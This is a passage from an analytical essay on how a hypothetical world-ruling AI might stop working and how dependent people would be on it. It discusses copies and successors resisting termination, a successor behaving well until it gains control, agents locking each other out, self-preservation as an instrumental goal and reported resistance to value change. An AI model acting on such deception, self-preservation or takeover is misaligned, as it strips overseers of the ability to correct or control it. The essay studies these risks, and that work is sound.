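A fork is a second version of the AI, with slightly different settings and about the same resources as the original. Turchin and Denkenberger think a fork could arise during self-modification, if the AI builds and tests a successor, then decides to terminate it, and the successor resists.

A successor with the same goal as its parent would have a reason to accept being rejected, because a faulty ruler would serve that goal badly. But the parent would mostly reject successors that had turned out differently from what it wanted, and those are the most likely to object. The parent would still have a large advantage, since it could test the successor on isolated machines and cut the power. It would lose some of that advantage if the only realistic test was to put the successor in charge of a real system.

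A clever successor might avoid a fight by behaving well until the parent handed over control, and only then following its own goals. People would have a different ruler, perhaps a worse one, but the system would keep working.

Forks could also happen by accident, for example if a network failure caused a backup to start while the original was still running. By the time the connection returned, the two copies might have given conflicting orders, and it would not be obvious which should stop. A rule made in advance could settle this, such as that the older copy always keeps running, provided both could tell which was older.

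### Parts too far away to command

Turchin and Denkenberger also consider a revolt by robots on space expeditions, which the AI could not control continuously. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and about 4.2 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun.

If machines at Proxima Centauri revolted, news would reach Earth 4.2 years later, and an order to stop would take another 4.2 years to arrive. If the machines doubled their factories every year, they would have more than 300 times as many by then. Any loyal guards the AI posted there would be just as far from its control. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a related case in which independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions and coordinating them all becomes permanently impossible.

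This is a serious problem for an AI that wants to rule a galaxy, but it threatens people on Earth much less. Anything sent by rebels at another star would take more than four years to arrive, and the AI on Earth could keep working in the meantime. The ruler could respond to a revolt on Mars within an hour, at least by radio.

Delays can also cause trouble between parts in the same building. In another setting in *Worse Together*, personal assistants shared a group order or booking, and one user had a special request. In at least 94% of finished runs, the request was sent to the agent that completed the order, but that agent received it in time in only 47–67% of runs, depending on the model. When Paliskara and colleagues made agents read their waiting messages before completing an order, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with about 46% when they reran them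 without this change.

### Why copies might have nothing to fight over

If every copy of the AI wants the same impersonal thing, such as the largest possible number of healthy people, no copy gains by taking resources from another that would use them equally well. A fight would waste resources that both want to use for health. Human soldiers and officials also want safety, status and money for themselves, but an AI's copies need not.

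Copies could also check each other far more closely than people can. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that supervisors might read an AI system's thoughts directly, and a ruler could reset any copy whose goals had changed. If each of a million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of changing its goals in a given year, at least one would probably change that year, but a single rebel would have little chance against the other 999,999. If all million changed in the same way, they would again agree with each other. A civil war would require a group of copies that is large enough to resist the rest and has different goals from them.

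This is a good argument, and it probably rules out most simple stories of revolt, but it depends on the goal being impersonal. If training taught each copy to maximise "my reward", two copies with identical code would have different goals, because "my" would refer to a different copy in each case. Anthropic saw copies of one model settle on the same strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and all betray each other at the same time. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both lose if both do it. But in a pricing game, copies with separate profits quickly agreed to keep prices high, so selfish goals don't always lead to conflict.

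Copies that learn different things can also come into conflict while sharing a goal. Suppose two copies both want to save lives. From its own data, each expects its preferred flood plan to save 100 more people than the other's plan, and a struggle for control would kill 20 people. By either copy's estimate, giving way would mean 100 more deaths than getting its own plan. Fighting with an even chance of winning would mean 70 more on average, 50 from the risk of losing and 20 from the struggle itself. Tossing a coin would mean only 50 more, and pooling the data would probably be better still. The copies would fight only if they had no time to compare evidence, or if neither trusted the other to keep to an agreement.

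Inspection should help with trust, but it has limits. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a proposal for separate AIs to show each other their source code and merge their goals, but object that an AI could fake the code. Copies of one AI could compare themselves with a stored original, which is harder to fake. But if an AI's goals are spread through everything it has learned, as *AGI and Lock-in* says human values seem to be, the comparison might show that a copy had changed without showing whether its goals had.

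Resets could fail because of how the copies interact. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents can each be corrigible (accept correction) while the group they form is not. For example, every copy might accept its own shutdown but also have the job of restarting any neighbour that stops.

### Central or spread out?

Turchin and Denkenberger write that a less centralised AI, built more like the internet, may resist bugs better but be more prone to what they call "AI wars". To keep its hospitals and farms running after the centre crashes, a region needs its own machines and plans, and the authority to use them. These also allow it to ignore orders from a centre that is working properly.

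Copies of the AI that differ enough to have different bugs are less likely to all fail at once from the same cause, but they are also more likely to reach different decisions, which adds to the risk that they turn on each other.

| Design | A serious bug in the central software | A disagreement among the parts |
|---|---|---|
| One centre, and parts that only obey | Everything may stop | The centre decides |
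| Identical copies that can each run a region | Every region may stop, if all share the bug | Unlikely, unless their instructions or experience differ |
| Different copies that can each run a region | Some regions keep running | Most likely to become a conflict |
| Different copies with an agreed leader | Some regions keep running | The leader decides, if the parts still accept it |

The last design looks the most promising, and the experiments with teams give it some support. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader to their teams of Claude agents in the computing experiment. In some versions only the leader could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. At every team size, both kinds of team did better than teams without a leader. An advisory leader is especially interesting for a ruling AI because the other agents can carry on if the leader crashes, although they would presumably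 do worse.

But these agents were not in conflict with their leader. If a group of copies came to believe that their leader was faulty, a leader that could only give advice could do little about it. A leader that held all the controls could stop them, but if it crashed, everything might stop.

### How a conflict could stop services that every side wants

In one of Anthropic's tests, agents managed jobs for a system that could handle only a limited number. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, each trying to get its own jobs through rather than to block the system. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

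A dispute inside a ruling AI could go the same way. For example, two groups of copies might run a continent's power grid, each acting only to protect it. If one group concludes that the other's software has a dangerous bug and cuts off its access, the other may see this as an attack and cut off the first group in return. Power stations would then receive contradictory orders, or none that they will accept, and their safety equipment would shut them down. The blackout would also take down the network the two groups need to communicate.

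Fear of an outage can be a reason to use force. In the experiment with three programming languages, one copy considered locking the others out because an endless cycle of replacements might make the program unusable.

Most conflicts would probably not end the AI's rule. If one side won, it would have good reason to get the power back on, and a short fight might do no more harm than a bad outage. A late-stage failure would require a struggle that neither side could win or settle before people ran out of food, or one that destroyed what the winner needed for repairs. The truces among newer models are encouraging. But in many of the runs where the copies made peace, they also asked a human to settle the dispute, and after a takeover there might be no human with the authority or knowledge to do so.

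## Could it finish its task, give up or choose to end itself?

A ruling AI could stop even if its hardware and code were sound and its parts agreed with each other. It might finish its task, find no reason to go on, or calculate that it would do better to shut down. Turchin and Denkenberger add that nobody, including the AI itself, could predict whether or when it would halt. They base this on a theorem about computer programs.

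### What the halting problem rules out

A program halts if it eventually finishes, and otherwise it runs forever. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will halt on a given input, and no single method can do this correctly for every program and input.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose such a method existed. A programmer could then write a program *q* that takes another program *p* and uses the method to find out whether *p* would halt when given its own code. If the answer is yes, *q* loops forever, and if the answer is no, *q* halts at once. When *q* is given its own code, it therefore loops if the method predicts that it will halt, and halts if the method predicts that it will loop. The method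 is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which is usually credited with the theorem, never mentions halting. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and he proved that no general method can tell which machines will keep printing. Stephen Kleene published the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

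Turing's question is closer to the worry about a ruling AI, because a machine can stop printing without stopping work. For example, a program could print a digit each time it finds another pair of primes that differ by two. If there were only finitely many such pairs, it would eventually stop printing but keep searching larger numbers forever. A ruling AI could likewise keep computing while nobody received any food.

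Turchin and Denkenberger's conclusion doesn't follow from either result. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still prove whether some programs will halt. For example, a program whose only instruction is to repeat itself will never halt.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) settles much harder cases. It determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state Turing machines halts when started on a blank tape. These machines are very simple programs that read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape. Automated methods settled all but 13, and the contributors wrote individual proofs that those 13 never halt. One of them behaves chaotically for about 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many to run one by one, before it settles into a repeating pattern. A proof-checking program verified the whole argument.

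A ruling AI would be vastly larger, and these questions get harder with size. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. Proving that it runs forever would prove Goldbach's conjecture. Another machine, with 748 states, halts only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If they don't, the machine runs forever, but this can't be proved from those axioms.

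But a ruling AI doesn't have to be an arbitrary program. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that designers can assemble an AI from parts with proven properties. They also note that a single run of an ordinary neural network always halts, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic. An AI agent can be such a network plus an outer program that keeps calling it. That program may be a loop only a few lines long, and it's easy to prove that such a loop never exits as long as the machine running it works.

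Melo and colleagues propose, as a safety measure, that an AI should always reach a final state after a finite number of steps. A ruling AI that met this condition would stop by design, and something else would have to start it again.

The halting theorem also gives no probability that an AI will stop. It applies just as well to a program that has run a bank for thirty years. Any estimate has to come from the AI's goals and design.

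### Finishing the job

In *A Map*, Turchin argued that a self-improving AI becomes so good at solving problems that it can carry out any set of goals in a finite time, after which it stops. He also raised the objection that many goals never end. Unlike building a million houses, keeping people housed is never finished, because roofs leak and people have children. Most of the work that would make people depend on a ruling AI, such as supplying food and power, also never ends.

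Turchin replied that the AI could find a way to have such goals met after it had stopped. Perhaps it could, but then people would lose very little, because something else would still be mending the roofs. A disaster would happen only if that replacement failed too.

A finite goal doesn't guarantee that an AI will stop, either. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, describe an AI whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be certain that it has, so it makes more to be safe. If the goal is exactly a thousand, extra paperclips would mean failure, but the AI may keep recounting the ones it has made. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment. They assume the AI maximises expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability), never quite rules out having failed, and values nothing except reaching the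 goal.

The easiest of these assumptions to change is that the AI would value nothing else. A slight dislike of effort would be enough to let it finish. Suppose success has a utility of 1, the AI is 99.999% sure it has succeeded, and each further check finds and repairs half of the remaining errors. The first check adds 0.000005 to its expected utility and the second adds 0.0000025. If checking doesn't reduce its utility, the AI always has a reason to check again. If the effort of each check reduces its utility by 0.000001, the fourth check would lose more than it gains, so the AI stops after three.

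A deadline might also make an AI stop. Goldstein and Robinson think that goals with a deadline may be particularly resistant to entrenchment, though an AI that was unsure of the date might still carry on. An AI with a mandate to run the world until 2150 could therefore stop on time, leaving people who had relied on it for a century but had known when it would end.

### How a reward scale could make death the best option

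The most exact work on whether an AI would choose to end itself concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. After each action, AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to later rewards. It predicts by considering every environment that a computer program could generate and treating simpler ones as more likely. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it to work out what an ideally intelligent reward-seeker would do.

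AIXI's probabilities do not always add up to 1. Some of the programs it uses for prediction may stop producing output, and because of the halting problem, no general method can find and remove them all. If AIXI gives a 70% chance to one observation and 20% to the only other possible one, the remaining 10% is not assigned to any observation.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, since a dead agent observes nothing and does nothing further. After a history *h* and an action *a*, that chance is

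*L*(*h*, *a*) = 1 − Σ *ν*(*e* | *h*, *a*)

Here *ν* is the model that supplies the predictions, and the sum covers every observation and reward *e* that could come next.

On this reading, death is worth exactly zero, although nobody chose that number. The agent adds up the rewards it expects, and a future that never happens adds nothing. Martin and colleagues proved that the agent would behave the same way if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. Death therefore looks attractive to the agent when its other rewards are below zero.

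Suppose an AI receives a reward of 0.6 each day it runs, and it values each day's reward 10% less than the previous day's. The weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so running forever is worth 6. Ending itself is worth 0, so it keeps running. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the scale goes from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. The daily reward becomes −0.4, and running forever is worth −4. Ending itself is still worth 0, so it is now the best option.

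| Choice | Rewards from 0 to 1 | Rewards from −1 to 0 | Rewards from −1 to 0, with death counted as −1 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| End itself | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Subtracting a constant normally makes no difference to a reward-seeking agent, because every option loses the same amount. But in this example, a long life loses 10 and death loses nothing. A designer can prevent the problem by lowering the value of death by the same amount, as in the right-hand column.

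Martin and colleagues proved the general version. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. The proofs apply to AIμ, an agent that already knows exactly how its environment works, and not to AIXI, which has to learn.

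However, positive rewards don't make an agent avoid every risk. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which a safe action brings a reward of 1 each time, while a risky one brings 2 but has an even chance of ending the agent before it receives the reward. The agent gives the first reward a weight of one half and halves the weight at each later step. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. But if the chance of death were one in four, taking the risk would be worth 1.2, and the agent would accept that danger at every step. This agent is very impatient, and one that weighted each step only 10% less than the last would still play safe at those odds.

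AIXI also becomes more confident of its own survival the longer it lasts. Suppose it starts out giving equal odds to a safe world and to one in which it has a 10% chance of dying each year. After ten years it gives the dangerous world a probability of 26%, and after fifty years about 0.5%. Only its own death could be evidence for the dangerous world, and it can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the danger on the path it is following falls towards zero, whatever the true danger is. This doesn't apply to dangers it avoids. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence about the jump, so it may go on believing that jumping would kill it.

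A ruling AI that reasoned this way might let its backups decay after a century without a crash. But it could watch its own copies and test systems fail, which would give it evidence that AIXI doesn't have.

It isn't clear that the missing probability should count as death. Hutter, who also worked on the earlier paper, and Wyeth write in the later one that they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. They think it could just as naturally stand for ignorance. They also consider a rule under which the agent assumes the worst about whatever it can't predict. On a scale from −1 to 0, the worst is −1 forever, so ending itself would be worth −10 in the example above, and the AI would keep running. They don't claim that this pessimism is justified either.

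Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently from AIXI. But any AI that plans ahead needs some way to value a future in which it no longer exists. If its designers leave that value at zero without thinking about it, and the AI comes to expect that continuing will be worth less than zero, it has a reason to stop.

### An AI that expects a bad future

Growiec and Prettner's list of ways a ruling AI could stop working includes switching itself off because it expects negative utility. For an AI that collects its own reward, the middle column of the table shows the calculation. It is hard to explain why an AI would do this only after taking over the world, since one that expected a bad future from the start could have ended itself before then. Something would have to worsen its prospects after the takeover, such as a shortage it could not fix.

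An AI that cared about people would have a reason to keep running, because their troubles would continue after it switched off and it could no longer help. It would stop only if it expected them to do better without it. People who relied on it for food would rarely do better after a sudden stop, so it would presumably hand over its work first.

The AI might instead conclude that people should stop existing. Growiec and Prettner give death a utility of zero and assume that consumption never falls below subsistence, so that being alive never scores less than zero. If consumption did fall below that level, an AI with the same utility function could rate a century of severe poverty as worse than extinction. This is the same mistake about where to put zero, but it would lead the AI to kill people rather than stop working.

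### Building an AI that seeks shutdown

Some researchers would like AI to end itself. Goldstein and Robinson propose AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, with barriers that keep them from reaching it too soon. For example, people could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off instead of using its new skill against anyone. Martin and colleagues similarly suggested that an AI designed to be suicidal might destroy itself once it became competent enough, before it improved itself into a superintelligence.

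An AI that wanted to shut itself down would be unlikely to end up running the world. If it could take over the world, it could surely reach its own off switch, so it would stop long before people came to depend on it. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a highly capable AI of this kind may shut down immediately.

The design could still go wrong. An AI might disempower humanity before trying to shut itself down, in case people responded to a failed attempt by preventing any more. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people might also block the takeover, so simply trying to shut down is more reliable. They mention a worse possibility, in which the AI regards all its copies as itself and tries to destroy the world so that none of them can ever run again. Either AI would probably end itself soon after taking control, and the harm would come from what it did before then.

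It is easier to imagine an AI stopping after people have come to depend on it if training goes slightly wrong and the AI learns to maximise the number of times it shuts down. It would need something to restart it each time, and might take over the world to make sure that happened. It would then keep switching itself off while it ruled, which people could perhaps live with if each shutdown were short.

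An AI that didn't care whether it kept running might seem safer, but theorems in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggest that one would be hard to build. Under conditions that look innocuous, agents will often try to get their shutdown button pressed or to prevent it, even when this sets back their other goals. For example, an AI might be exactly indifferent between running for one year and running for a hundred. It will then want to keep running if the hundred years become slightly better, and to stop if they become slightly worse.

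### Could it lose its sense of purpose?

Turchin's argument for a philosophical halt starts from the point, usually credited to David Hume, that facts about the world can't prove what anyone ought to do. In *A Map*, Turchin wrote that people act anyway because pain, instinct and emotion move them regardless of logic. An AI that can read and rewrite its own goals may lack this protection. It might see that its goals are arbitrary, and conclude that its task is meaningless and that it is best to stop.

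This doesn't follow for an AI that already has a goal. Suppose its goal is to keep people fed, and it realises that nothing in physics or logic requires this. It still has to choose between carrying on and stopping, and stopping is far worse by the goal it has, because people would go hungry. To prefer stopping, it would need another standard, such as a rule against pursuing goals it can't justify, and nothing in physics or logic requires that rule either.

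Turchin also suggested that the AI could simplify its goals to nothing. But it would judge that change by its current goal too, and an AI without goals wouldn't feed anyone. Growiec and Prettner argue more generally that any change of values runs counter to an AI's existing values, so the AI will resist it by default. They cite a 2024 study in which Greenblatt and colleagues observed such resistance in Anthropic's Claude.

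The argument applies more strongly to an AI that is supposed to work out what its goals should be. If it found no answer, it might have no basis left for judging what to do. Its designers could guard against this with a fallback, such as keeping every service running until the AI reached a conclusion.

In another of Turchin's examples, an AI that makes paperclips decides that the universe already contains infinitely many and that nothing can change the number. He calls the reasoning simplistic and offers it only as an illustration. An AI that believed it would gain nothing by either continuing or stopping, so its behaviour would depend on how it broke ties. It would stop if it acted only when it expected an improvement, but would keep making paperclips if it needed a reason to change course.

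Turchin thinks an AI might doubt that it exists. Goldstein and Robinson note that, by Descartes' argument, any thinking agent can be certain that it exists. An AI that wasn't persuaded would still lose nothing by carrying on, since its choices matter only if it exists.

An AI might also stop all outward activity if it learned to set its own reward, or if its concepts changed so much that its goal no longer referred to anything in the world.

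### Why most goals are a reason to keep running

An AI whose goal is to cure diseases will cure fewer if it is switched off, and the same is true of making paperclips or proving theorems. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with very different goals would therefore try to protect themselves, and Bostrom developed the argument in 2014. The argument doesn't require an AI to fear death. In Growiec and Prettner's summary, any open-ended final goal leads an AI to pursue the same secondary goals, including preserving itself, keeping its goals intact and acquiring resources.

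Most of the goals a ruling AI might have seem to give it a motive to survive, and so to keep backups, hold spare capacity and look for its own bugs. It could still fail because of a bug it hadn't found. And because it would want to survive mainly to achieve its goal, it would have a good reason to switch itself off and hand over to a successor that it expected to do better. People would notice only if the successor didn't work.

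The exceptions are goals that can be finished, goals with a deadline, reward scales on which continuing to run scores worse than stopping, and a desire for shutdown. An AI with either of the last two would probably stop before it ruled anything. One that has governed for forty years is therefore less likely to choose to destroy itself, though its record is weaker evidence if it is nearing the end of a finite task or if its prospects have recently become much worse.

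AI agents today sometimes sit idle even when nothing has broken, as some did in the shared-computing experiment by Paliskara and colleagues. A rule in Lenat's Eurisko that removed itself may be the nearest thing to software choosing to delete itself. We can infer little about a ruling AI from either case. Eurisko kept running without the rule. The idle agents had one night's work to do in a simulation, and an AI that gave up as easily as they did could hardly have taken over the world.

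## How dependent would people be on such a system?

However the AI stopped, the harm would depend on what people could still do for themselves. They might be unable to operate the world's machines, such as chip factories with no control rooms. Knowledge of how things worked might exist only in the AI. People might also have lost their skills, or never learned them, because the AI did the work.

Each kind of dependence would need its own remedy. A good manual could supply some missing knowledge within days, but training a surgeon takes years, and no training would help someone run a factory that has no controls for people to use. Growiec and Prettner expect technology under a ruling AI to become unintelligible to people, in which case even a complete manual might be useless.

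### How far could output fall?

Growiec and Prettner's model of the economy starts from the idea that production needs hardware and instructions:

*Y* = *F*(*X*, *S*), with *X* = *F*₁(*K*, *L*) and *S* = *F*₂(*H*, *Ψ*)

*Y* is output. *X* is hardware, meaning everything that does useful physical work, and it combines machines *K* with human physical labour *L*. *S* is the instructions that direct the hardware, and it combines human thinking *H* with digital software *Ψ*. Growiec and Prettner assume that hardware and instructions are complementary, so more of one does little good without the other. For example, a thousand tractors can't plough a field if nothing directs them. But software can replace human thinking once AI can do every task, just as an excavator can replace people with shovels.

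In the model, human thinking is itself a product, *H* = *AhN*, where *A* is the level of technology, *h* is the average person's skill and *N* is the population. The model therefore covers all three kinds of dependence. Machines that people can't run no longer count towards *K*, lost knowledge lowers *A*, and lost skill lowers *h*. Since *A* and *h* are multiplied, a 30% fall in each would leave people with 49% of their former ability to direct production.

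A simple version with invented numbers shows what could happen after a stop. Suppose output equals the smaller of *X* and *S*. Before the AI, both are 1, so output is 1. The AI raises both to 100, so output rises to 100. When the AI stops, its software is gone. People can run 1% of the machines, so *X* falls to 1. They have kept half their former skills, so *S* falls to 0.5. Output is then 0.5, half its level before the AI.

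The last column of the table uses a looser formula, *Y* = 2/(1/*X* + 1/*S*), in which plenty of one input partly makes up for a shortage of the other.

| Machines people can run | Skills they have kept | Output, strict formula | Output, looser formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.18 |

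In the strict version, output falls below its starting point entirely because people have lost skill. Being able to run every machine wouldn't help, because people couldn't direct them all, and the share of usable machines matters only if it is below 0.5%. In the looser version, running all the machines would bring output back to about where it started. So the result depends mainly on how much skill people keep and how far good machines can make up for poor skills.

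The example leaves out some things that would help. People can dig and carry, so hardware would not fall to zero even if every machine stopped, and they would start relearning at once. A larger population would not help much, because if it had doubled under the AI, total output after the stop would be 1 instead of 0.5, but twice as many people would have to share it. The model also doesn't distinguish between losing food and losing entertainment.

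### Do people lose skills they stop using?

The argument that automation weakens skills is much older than modern AI. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, discusses industrial plants and aircraft where a computer does the routine work and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, so an expert who has only been watching may overcorrect and make the process swing above and below its target. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. Yet they usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal.

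Bainbridge also reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack them. Forty years under a ruling AI would be long enough for such skills to disappear almost everywhere. If workers' ages were spread evenly between 20 and 65 at the takeover, only about 11% would still be of working age forty years later, and none of those would have had more than five years' experience before the takeover.

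The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4% of the time in the three months before the AI was introduced (795 examinations) and 22.4% of the time in the three months after (648 examinations).

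*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the patients in the two periods differed, that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and that two other measures did not fall significantly. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. One of the other measures, the average number of adenomas found per examination, fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the main result. Chance could explain that drop, but it is hardly evidence against the main result. The detection of advanced adenomas did not change, which is harder to reconcile with a real loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

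A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no overall loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed about the same.

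Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any loss may fade once people work without AI again. They also cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held up over three years, though doctors may improve in that time anyway. A published comment on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring.

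If skill losses do fade, people who once had a skill might recover it fairly soon after a ruling AI stopped. But the AI in these studies only marked possible growths, and the doctors still did the rest of the procedure, so they got far more practice than people would if an AI did the whole job.

Some workers keep what they have learned from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. When the assistant went down unexpectedly, workers who had been using it still did better than workers who had never had it, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. This is probably the nearest thing to a small test of an AI stopping, and the result was encouraging, though the assistant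 had been suggesting answers to people who still handled the conversations themselves.

### Would people learn the skills at all?

After several decades, most people alive would never have done the AI's work, so experiments on learning are more relevant to them than studies of experienced doctors.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that knew the answers, but it disappeared without warning before the last three problems. On those three, people who had used the assistant skipped more problems and got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for answers. When the researchers tested everyone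 before the AI appeared, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

Each session lasted only about 15 minutes. In the second experiment, people who mostly asked for direct answers later got 65% right, while those who asked for hints got 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect who they were. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once that help was gone, and how much they kept reasoning for themselves mattered more than how often they asked.

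The same can happen at work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers had to learn something new. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and they hadn't finished significantly faster.

Other trials found that AI improved people's unaided performance, or that its effect depended on its design. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. An ordinary chatbot improved their maths practice by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints improved practice even more and caused no detectable loss. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Fan concludes that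 none of this evidence supports a claim about whole populations in either direction.

A ruling AI could therefore be an excellent teacher if it wanted people to learn. The trials didn't test what happens if it simply does the work for forty years, but people who have never operated on a patient or repaired a transformer can't do those jobs well. Whether enough people would keep practising is much less certain.

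### How competition could remove people without a takeover

Dependence might begin long before any AI ruled the world. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how people could lose their essential roles even if no AI seizes power. Suppose two freight companies compete, and one lets an AI make all its decisions while the other has people check every route. If the AI decides faster and better, the second company loses customers until it copies its rival or closes. Each company acts sensibly, but together they remove the people who know how to run freight without AI.

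Several other pressures also make people more dependent on AI. A company can copy an AI system in moments, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that often have no equivalent for AI. The loss of skill can begin before AI is good enough to do the job. A student who expects AI to design power grids in ten years has little reason to spend six years learning how, and a company has little reason to pay for the training. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, calls this anticipatory disinvestment. The resulting shortage of engineers makes the AI more necessary.

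People might stay rich while losing influence, or they might become unable to afford necessities. The first outcome may be more dangerous if the AI later stops. Output would be rising and nobody would be going hungry, so few people would notice that they could no longer produce the goods themselves.

People would become more dependent on a more reliable system. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a company that decides how much to involve its workers in tasks that an AI does better. Involving them lowers output now but preserves skills for when the AI fails. The less often it fails, the less those skills are worth as a fallback. For example, suppose practice lowers a company's yearly output by 1% and would save 20% of a year's output in a failure. Practice is worthwhile if the AI fails more than once every twenty years. If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000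 a year, practice saves an average of only 0.02% of output a year, and the company has good reason to drop it.

Competition can sometimes preserve people's skills. In the same model, workers prefer jobs that teach them something useful, so a company that wants to attract them may keep them involved even as its AI becomes more capable. Governments can also require a human pilot or doctor. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that companies will use their growing wealth to change such rules, and that they will have no reason to attract workers with good jobs once they no longer need them. These are all arguments about incentives, and no country has yet gone through the whole process.

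A singleton would have no rivals, so it could reopen the training colleges as soon as it took power. But by then it might have to teach skills that no living person had.

### Would a careful ruler keep people in practice?

Unlike the company, a ruler that cared about people would count the deaths and suffering that could follow a stop as well as the lost output. If practice could prevent harm equivalent to losing 200 years of output, and the risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, practice would be worth 20% of yearly output, or twenty times its cost in the example above.

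There are known ways to keep people's skills in use. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Singh and colleagues list current versions, such as making staff handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they may use it. The oil company Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem before they turn to AI. A ruling AI could use such methods on a huge scale, and also fit its factories with manual controls and publish designs that people can understand.

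Bainbridge's paper also shows why this would take effort. People can't simulate a fault nobody has imagined, so they would have to learn general strategies as well as fixed drills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because ordinary work gives their operators so little experience. Under a ruling AI, people would have to give up part of their lives to practise for an emergency that neither they nor their grandparents had ever seen, and they might well prefer a more comfortable life without the training.

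Even an AI ruler that didn't care about people could want them for repairs, since a crashed AI can't always restart itself. But people who know how to restart an AI probably also know how to stop it. A ruler that feared its subjects would have to weigh the risk of a crash nobody could repair against the risk of a revolt by its engineers.

Some populations might also stay outside the system, because they refused its services or because it never reached them. If 1% of today's population did so, that would be about 80 million people, whose output might not fall at all when the AI stopped. A world average would hide this. For humanity's survival, a few self-sufficient regions could matter more than the skills of everyone else. But a village that grows its own food and gets its seed, medicine and pumps from the AI still depends on it, and the AI may also have been protecting the village from epidemics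 or hungry neighbours.

### What does present reliance on AI show?

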